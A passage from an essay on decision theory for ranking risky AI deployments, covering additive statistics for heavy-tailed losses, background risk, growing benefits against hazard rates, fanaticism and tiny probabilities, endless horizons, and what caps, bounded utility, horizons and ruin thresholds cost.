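| Bounded gambles | The mean, many cautious and risk-seeking rules, and the best and worst outcomes |
| Unbounded gambles with tails thinner than any exponential | The mean and many cautious and risk-seeking rules |
| All gambles with a finite mean | The mean only |
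| All gambles | None, except giving every gamble a value of zero |

Fritz, Mu and Tamuz (2019), in *Monotone additive statistics on heavy-tailed convolution semigroups*, prove the results in the last two rows. The mean can be multiplied by a positive constant, which doesn't affect the ranking. They also show that the mean is the only rule for the smaller class of gambles whose tails fall at least exponentially fast.

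The third row follows from a result about adding independent noise. *Stochastic Dominance Under Independent Noise* (Pomatto, Strack and Tamuz, 2019) shows that if gamble X has a higher mean than gamble Y, some independent random amount Z makes X + Z first-order dominate Y + Z. A monotone rule must then value X + Z at least as highly as Y + Z. If the rule is also additive, we can subtract the value of Z from both sides, so X must be worth at least as much as Y, and the rule has to follow the mean.

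The random amount, Z, need not be extremely large. Pomatto and colleagues consider an even chance of gaining $12 or losing $10. Adding a suitable Z with a standard deviation of $3,525 makes accepting this gamble dominate rejecting it. The distribution of Z is almost a bell curve, but it needs a small component with heavy tails. The argument therefore doesn't apply to a rule for bounded gambles, because such a rule need not assign Z a value.

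No useful rule is left once we include gambles with infinite means. When a gamble never loses money and has an infinite mean, we can cap its gain at n. The rule must then value the capped version in proportion to its mean, which grows without limit as n rises. The original gamble dominates every capped version, so its value would have to exceed every finite number.

Fritz and colleagues do find exceptions for some classes that include some, but not all, gambles with infinite means. For example, if the chance of gaining more than n falls roughly as k/n, the rule that assigns the gamble the value k is monotone and additive. When two such gains are independent, a very large total nearly always comes from just one of them, so their values of k add up. But this rule depends only on the tail, and gives every gamble with a finite mean a value of zero.

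*Two Moments for Risk-Monotone Additive Statistics* (Whitmeyer, 2026) replaces monotonicity with the requirement that the rule never ranks a gamble above a less spread-out one with the same mean. If every gamble has a finite variance, a rule that assigns guaranteed amounts their face value must be the mean minus c times the variance, with c at least zero. If some variances are infinite, as the Pareto agent's is, c must be zero and only the mean remains. The variance term can also lower a gamble's value when its outcomes improve. With c = 0.1, a guaranteed gain of 1 has a value of 1, but adding a 1 percent chance of another 100 lowers the value to −7.9.

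These theorems show what a cautious company must give up if it doesn't follow the mean, but they don't prove that it should follow the mean. It can restrict its rule to bounded losses, accept that some gambles tie because their values are all infinitely negative, or drop additivity, which makes the value of one agent depend on what else the company is doing.

A company's other risks may still settle whether it should accept an agent. *Background Risk and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion* (Mu, Pomatto and colleagues, 2021) shows that accepting a gamble first-order dominates rejecting it if the gamble's Aumann–Serrano index is small enough relative to an independent, heavy-tailed background risk. The narrow claims agent has an index of 7.8, or £78,000. If the company's other profits follow a Laplace distribution, which has exponential tails on both sides, a standard deviation of about £111,000 is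 enough for accepting the agent to dominate. Any company that prefers more money to less should then accept it, however cautious the company is. This result covers only the company's own money, and customers whose records leak still gain nothing.

### Benefits that outgrow the hazard

Suppose a deployment's yearly benefit starts at v and grows at a rate of g, while ρ is the discount rate and λ the hazard of a terminal harm. With no extra loss when the harm happens, the expected benefit over T years is

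V = v × (e^((g − ρ − λ)T) − 1) / (g − ρ − λ).

If g is below ρ + λ, this approaches v/(ρ + λ − g) as T increases. If g is equal to or above ρ + λ, it grows without limit. (When they are equal, V is simply vT.)

In the net-value example, the fast deployment starts at 10 units a year with a hazard of 2 percent, and the cautious one starts at 7 units with a hazard of 0.5 percent. If benefits grow by 4 percent a year and the discount rate is 1 percent, both have infinite expected value over an endless horizon, so expected value can rank them only over finite horizons.

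| Horizon | Fast deployment | Cautious deployment |
|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 221 | 182 |
| 40 years | 492 | 481 |
| 50 years | 649 | 697 |
| 100 years | 1,718 | 3,131 |

The cautious deployment overtakes the fast one after about 42 years and stays ahead. One solution is to prefer whichever deployment is ahead at every horizon beyond some date. This rule leaves some pairs unranked, because the lead can switch between two deployments forever.

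The large totals also come from increasingly unlikely outcomes. Over 500 years, half of the fast deployment's expected value comes after year 431, but the deployment has only about a one in 5,600 chance of lasting that long. Ranking by expected value lets this small chance determine the order, and philosophers disagree about whether that is reasonable.

### Tiny probabilities of enormous value

Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas set out the problem in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values*. In a version with invented numbers, someone who is certain to receive one more year of good life can trade it for a 99 percent chance of ten years. Each further trade multiplies the years by ten and cuts the chance by 1 percent of its current value. Each trade looks very attractive on its own, but after 2,000 of them the person has a one in 540 million chance of 10^2000 years and will almost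 certainly die immediately.

Beckstead and Thomas argue that every way of ranking risky prospects has at least one of three unwelcome features. A ranking may be reckless, placing a tiny chance of an enormous good above a certain good. It may be timid, meaning that at some point no increase in the reward, however large, makes up for a slightly greater risk. Or it may be intransitive, meaning that each prospect in a series can rank above the one before it without the last ranking above the first.

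Hayden Wilkinson defends the reckless answer in *In Defense of Fanaticism*. He finds it strange but thinks the alternatives are worse. For instance, someone who rejects it may have to accept that which option is better depends on events the decision can't affect, such as how well people lived in ancient Egypt.

When utility is bounded, the choice between two options can depend on value that neither affects. Suppose the utility of a total value x is x/(x + 100), which is always below 1. A certain benefit of 100 has a utility of 0.5, while a 40 percent chance of 10,000 has an expected utility of 0.396, so the certain benefit is better. Now suppose a distant civilisation already contains 10,000 units of value that neither option affects. The certain benefit then raises utility by about 0.0001, and the gamble raises it by 0.002 on average, so the gamble is better.

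A supporter of bounded utility could count only the value that a decision affects, but judging each gamble in isolation can lead to a combination of choices that another combination dominates. Rabin and Weizsäcker proved this in 2009 for everyone except people whose risk tolerance doesn't depend on wealth, as Mu and colleagues note in their paper on background risk.

Unbounded utility has its own difficulty, because it allows a gamble to be better than any prize it could pay. Suppose a gamble pays 2 units of utility with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8, and so on. Each outcome adds 1 to the expected utility, so the total is infinite. Someone maximizing expected utility who had just won a million units would therefore want to give them back and play again.

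Another practical objection to letting tiny probabilities decide a ranking is that nobody can tell whether a chance is one in 540 million or one in 540 billion. A ranking that depends on the difference is little more than a guess. One example is the dispute over whether to give lasting safety for humanity a 1 percent probability, which Thorstad rejects. Bounded utility reduces the effect of such guesses but doesn't make them more accurate.

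### An endless horizon

With a constant hazard λ, the chance of avoiding a catastrophe for T years is e^(−λT), which approaches zero as T increases, however small λ is. Over an endless horizon, a catastrophe is therefore eventually certain whether the hazard is one in a billion a year or 50 percent a year. Two deployments with these hazards would tie in the ranking, even though the expected time to a catastrophe is a billion years for the first and two years for the second.

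The chance of lasting forever is e^(−H), where H is the total hazard over all time, so it is above zero only if H is finite. A hazard that falls towards zero isn't enough. The hazards below all start at 2 percent a year, and the last two at first fall at the same rate of 5 percent a year. (The figures are invented.)

| Hazard after t years | Chance of lasting 100 years | Chance of lasting 1,000 years | Chance of lasting forever |
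|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 14% | Two in a billion | 0 |
| 2% / (1 + t/20) | 49% | 21% | 0 |
| 2% × e^(−t/20) | 67% | 67% | 67% |

In the second row, the hazard falls to 0.04 percent after 1,000 years and keeps falling, but its sum grows without limit. In the third row, the total hazard is 0.02 × 20, or 0.4. Nobody could use incident records from the first few years to tell these two deployments apart.

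If the company isn't sure which kind of hazard it faces, the chance of lasting forever depends on the probability it gives to the third kind. That chance is 6.7 percent if the probability is 10 percent, and 13.4 percent if it is 20 percent. A ranking over an endless horizon therefore depends entirely on beliefs about the distant future, and halving the hazard for the next century may not affect the ranking at all if the later hazard stays constant.

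Comparing whole profiles avoids some of these ties. A constant hazard of 0.1 percent is safer than one of 1 percent at every finite date, so stochastic dominance still ranks it first. Ranking profiles that cross still requires a horizon or some way of weighting the dates.

### What each repair costs

A cap makes every average loss finite, and sometimes the cap reflects a real limit. A company with assets of 1,000 can't pay more than that, so its own average loss from an incident with the Pareto agent is 5.99. The other 5.01 falls on its customers or the public. The company would choose the Pareto agent over the one with a fixed loss of 7, even though the Pareto agent's full average loss is 11. It would also have no financial reason to stop a loss of 2,000 from becoming 2 million.

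A limit on what a company can lose also makes small gambles more attractive. Mu and colleagues show in their work on background risk that a company whose wealth has a floor can scale down any bounded gamble with a positive average until accepting it dominates rejecting it, even if the background risk has thin tails. Capping losses to make the calculation possible can therefore remove a reason for caution.

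Bounded utility makes expected benefits finite without a sharp cut-off, but somebody has to choose how quickly utility levels off. If a benefit of x has utility x/(x + 100), a certain benefit of 100 is better than a 40 percent chance of 10,000. If the utility is x/(x + 1,000), the gamble is better, with an expected utility of 0.36 against 0.09. A ceiling also makes people timid when they are already sure of a large benefit. With x/(x + 100), a certain benefit of 900 has a utility of 0.9, so it is better than an 89 percent chance of any benefit, however large.

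A finite horizon suits a five-year contract, but it leaves out everything that happens afterwards. The company could make a deployment look safer by postponing a dangerous upgrade until the month after the contract ends. For a technology that affects later generations, there is no obvious end date, and the choice can change the ranking. In the example of growing benefits, moving the horizon from 40 to 45 years reverses it. Discounting avoids an abrupt cutoff, but it gives a finite total only if benefits grow more slowly than the discount rate and hazard rate combined.

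The company could instead rule out ruin first, and consider benefits only when choosing among the options that remain. If it insists on the lowest possible chance of ruin, the smallest difference in risk outweighs any benefit. It would reject an agent that earns a thousand times as much as another because its chance of ruin was 0.5001 percent instead of 0.5 percent. A threshold of 1 percent is less extreme, because both agents pass and the company can choose the more profitable one. But ten independent deployments that each carry a 0.9 percent chance of ruin also pass, and together they carry an 8.6 percent chance, so the limit has to apply to the combined risk of everything the company runs. It also needs a time horizon, because over unlimited time every deployment with a constant hazard of ruin would exceed the limit.
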